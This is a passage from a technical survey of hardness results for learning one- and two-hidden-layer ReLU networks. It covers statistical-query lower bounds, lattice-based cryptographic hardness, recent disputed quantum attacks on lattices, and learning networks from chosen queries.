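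Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, built such a family from two-layer networks. Each network uses ℓ of the d coordinates and has 2^ℓ neurons, one for each way of assigning input weights of ±1/√ℓ to those coordinates. A neuron's output weight is the product of the signs of its input weights. Reversing the sign of any one of the ℓ coordinates then reverses the sign of the network's output. If two networks use different sets of coordinates, some coordinate belongs to only one set, and reversing its sign flips one network's output but not the other's. The average product of the two outputs is therefore zero.

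With d = 100 and ℓ = 10, there are 1.7 × 10^13 networks, each with 1,024 neurons. Once we scale them to mean square 1, a learner with τ = 0.001 needs at least 17 million queries, each with the accuracy that a million examples provide. In general, the learner needs d^Ω(log k) queries unless its tolerance is as small as d^(−Ω(log k)), where Ω hides a constant factor. As k grows with d, this number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in d, and this tolerance shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. The bound covers gradient descent on the squared loss for any trained network of polynomial size, including very wide ones.

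Stochastic gradient descent is formally outside the model because it processes examples one at a time. Goel and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent can simulate any polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for it would again imply P ≠ NP.

### Networks whose moments cancel

A stronger bound comes from Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*. They place the weight vectors at equal angles around a circle in a plane and alternate the output weights between +1 and −1. With eight ReLU neurons, the network simplifies to

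f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − √2 max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

Rotating the plane by 45 degrees swaps the positive and negative neurons, so f changes sign. This means f oscillates at least four times around the circle. A polynomial of degree 3 or less oscillates at most three times, so its average product with f is zero. All the moments that NN-LIFT uses are therefore zero, although f has a root-mean-square size of 0.34. With k neurons, where k is a multiple of 4, the average product of f with any polynomial of degree below k/2 is zero.

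The next step is to make the plane hard to find. A d-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular planes, with pairwise overlaps close to 1/√d. If we place a copy of f in each, the first k/2 − 1 degrees contribute nothing to the correlation between two copies, and each higher degree contributes a higher power of the overlap, so the correlation is only about d^(−k/4).

Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that, for a network of k neurons in d dimensions, a correlational learner needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a query of accuracy d^(−Ω(k)) to reach a small constant error. Ignoring constants, that accuracy requires about d^(k/4) examples, which is 10^20 for 40 neurons in 100 dimensions. With unlimited computation, a polynomial number of examples is enough.

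A learner that squares the labels escapes this bound. For these planar networks,

E[y²(x xᵀ − I)] = E[y²] · P,

where P is the projection onto the hidden plane. The top two eigenvectors of this matrix reveal the plane from a number of examples proportional to d, and the rest is a two-dimensional problem. This agrees with the result of Damian, Lee and Bruna that second-order averages of transformed labels are enough for any fixed ReLU network. The lower bound is therefore a limit on correlational methods, and not evidence that these particular networks are hard to learn.

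General statistical queries can be powerful when the labels are real numbers. Vempala and Wilmes showed in 2019 that polynomially many queries suffice for any class in which two different functions almost never take the same value. This advantage disappears when y is always ±1, because every query q(x, y) then equals one function of x plus y times another, so a general query reduces to a correlational one. Goel and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for all statistical query algorithms when the network determines only the probability that y = 1.

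### Hardness from cryptography

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, obtained the first general SQ bound for ReLU networks with real-valued, noiseless labels. Their networks have a second hidden layer. The proof turns a hard problem on bits into one on Gaussian inputs, using a technique that Daniely and Vardi introduced in 2021:

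1. Take an example (x, f(x)) where x is a string of bits. For each bit, draw a random Gaussian magnitude and give it a positive sign for 1 and a negative sign for 0. The result z is a Gaussian input.
2. Build a network that reads the bits back from z with steep ramps. A ramp is ambiguous when a coordinate of z is close to zero, so extra neurons suppress the output there.
3. Label z with the output of this network. Anyone who knows x, f(x) and z can calculate the label without knowing f.

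A learner for the Gaussian problem would therefore solve the problem on bits. Any two of these networks agree on a sizeable share of inputs, so the algorithm of Vempala and Wilmes does not apply. Chen and colleagues start from parities and show that an SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial to reach a squared error of 1/poly(d). This bound requires no unproved assumption.

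They also cover algorithms outside the SQ model, but for those they assume that Learning with Rounding is hard. In that problem, an algorithm is given random integer vectors x, each with the value of w·x modulo q rounded to a coarser scale, where w is secret. A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would make it possible to solve Learning with Rounding in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time, when q is polynomial.

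The result of Li and colleagues applies to two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer. It starts from Continuous Learning with Errors (CLWE), whose samples consist of a Gaussian input x and the number

z = γ w·x + small noise, modulo 1,

where w is a secret direction. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is uniform and independent of x. Applying the triangle wave φ to z gives φ(γ w·x) with a small error. This error is awkward, because it depends on x. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise that is much larger than the error but still small compared with the wave, which makes the labels almost indistinguishable from a wave with purely Gaussian noise.

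A two-layer network can closely approximate the wave, so we can run the supposed learner on these labels. If z came from a secret direction, the learner predicts fresh labels slightly better than guessing their mean would. If z was uniform, the labels are independent of x, and no predictor can do better than that guess. Measuring the learner's error on fresh examples therefore solves CLWE.

By an earlier theorem, an efficient algorithm for CLWE with γ ≥ 2√d would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of d independent vectors, and GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether its shortest nonzero vector is shorter than t or has length at least αt. Cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, solves this for any α that is polynomial in d. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all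 two-layer ReLU networks whose width grows slightly faster than √(d log d), even to an error just below that of predicting the mean.

This bears on the question Barron left open in 1993. The hardness proof also works for the smooth wave cos(2πγ w·x)/(2π), whose Barron constant is γ. With γ = 2√d, the constant is 20 at d = 100. If we cut off rare large inputs and noise values, Barron's bound guarantees that the best-fitting network learns this target from polynomially many examples. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can match that guarantee for every target with a small Barron constant.

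Even if the noise is far smaller than any inverse polynomial, of size 2^(−d^η) with η below 1/2, an efficient learner would greatly improve on the LLL algorithm of 1982, the best known method for such lattice problems. When the noise is exponentially small, however, methods based on LLL do learn the cosine wave. Li and colleagues leave open whether a similarly brittle method could learn every two-layer ReLU network.

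### Whether the lattice assumption still stands

Two announcements have put the assumption in doubt, but neither has overturned it. In April 2024, Yilei Chen (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for Learning with Errors, the standard discrete relative of CLWE. It would have solved GapSVP for all n-dimensional lattices with an approximation factor α of about n^4.5. Eight days later, Chen reported a bug in the ninth step, with no known fix, and withdrew the claim (Schneier 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*).

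In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Earlier reductions connect that problem to lattices and to Learning with Errors. According to fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, critical errors had been found by 15 August, and the algorithm does not run in polynomial time. PostQuantum's *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) adds that several main proofs were only sketches, and that a no-go result against the claim has not been withdrawn.

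A valid quantum attack would weaken the evidence for hardness but would not provide a learning algorithm for classical computers. The reduction from CLWE to learning is classical, so an efficient classical learner would still give an efficient classical algorithm for CLWE. The attack would also remove much of the evidence that Learning with Rounding is hard, since that evidence rests partly on the problem's relation to Learning with Errors.

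### Why the positive theorems survive

Each hard family violates the conditions of the theorems that guarantee efficient learning. NN-LIFT and the method of Zhong and colleagues require linearly independent weight vectors. Zheng's theorem and *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* require ReLUs without offsets and with non-negative output weights. The result of Damian, Lee and Bruna holds for a fixed target as d grows.

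| Hard two-layer family | Weight vectors | Output weights | What changes as d grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondelli and Montanari | Dependent, since k > d | Positive, but the neurons are cubic | Number of neurons and directions |
| Goel and colleagues | Dependent, with 2^ℓ in ℓ dimensions | Mixed signs | Number of neurons and directions |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | All in one plane | Mixed signs | Number of neurons |
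| Li and colleagues | All parallel, with offsets | Mixed signs | Number of neurons and speed of the wave |

The hard networks of Chen and colleagues have two hidden layers, so none of these positive theorems covers them.

Positive output weights help because they prevent cancellation. The second-order average of a ReLU network is proportional to Σ_j a_j w_j w_jᵀ, which cannot vanish when every a_j is positive. In the planar construction, the positive and negative terms cancel exactly.

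The wave shows that a sample bound for a fixed target can hide a very large constant. For any fixed speed γ, about C · d examples are enough for the method of Damian, Lee and Bruna, where C does not depend on d. But the second-order signal is of order e^(−2π²γ²), up to a power of γ. At γ = 20 the signal is around 10^(−3,400), so C is astronomically large.

### Choosing the inputs

The wave is easy to learn if the learner can choose inputs and see their labels. When the labels have no noise, the learner can pick any point, move a tiny distance along each of the 100 axes, and record how the label changes. These changes give the gradient, which is 20w or −20w unless the wave turns within that distance. The learner then knows w, up to its sign, after 101 queries.

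*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) extended this idea to every two-layer ReLU network, with offsets, mixed signs and any number of neurons. The algorithm reaches squared error ε under Gaussian inputs and does not require linear independence. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and the sizes of the weights and offsets.

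Along a random line through the input space, the network's output is piecewise linear, with one kink per neuron. The gradients on the two sides of a kink differ by that neuron's weight vector, up to sign. Kinks are hard to find when they are very close together. Three neurons can combine to produce a bump of width δ and zero everywhere else, and a binary search misses the bump because the slopes on either side of it are the same. Finding it takes about 1/δ queries.

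Chen, Klivans and Meka therefore divide the line into equal intervals and compare the gradients at the midpoints. They prove that kinks cluster too closely only when the neurons are so similar that a much smaller network can replace them. They then use linear regression to combine the neurons they found into a predictor.

Security researchers study the same problem under the name model extraction, in which an attacker copies a network by querying a public service. Deeper networks have some protection against this. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues showed in 2022 that, above some constant number of layers, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of polynomial size, even if it can choose the inputs, assuming that either Learning with Errors or the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, another standard basis for cryptography, is hard.

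Some deep networks can still be learned from queries. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers all the weights of a network with L layers of weights and activation z^q, where q is even and at least 4. It assumes noiseless answers, no offsets, layers that get narrower, non-negative weights after the first layer, and well-conditioned weight matrices with a gap between certain eigenvalues. The non-negative weights make the output a convex function of the input, so the region where the output is at most 1 is convex and the algorithm can sample uniformly from it. The algorithm uses the second moments of the sampled points and of the gradients there to recover the first layer's weight vectors, then recovers the remaining layers in turn.

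The number of queries grows as d^(L² + O(L)), while fitting the whole polynomial directly takes about d^(q^(L−1)). For q = 4 and L = 4, the exponent for direct fitting is 64, and the exponent for queries is 16 plus an unspecified multiple of 4. Tang and colleagues also prove that the neural tangent kernel needs nearly d^(q^(L−1)) random examples. They do not rule out a better method for random examples, so it remains open whether learning these networks efficiently requires queries.
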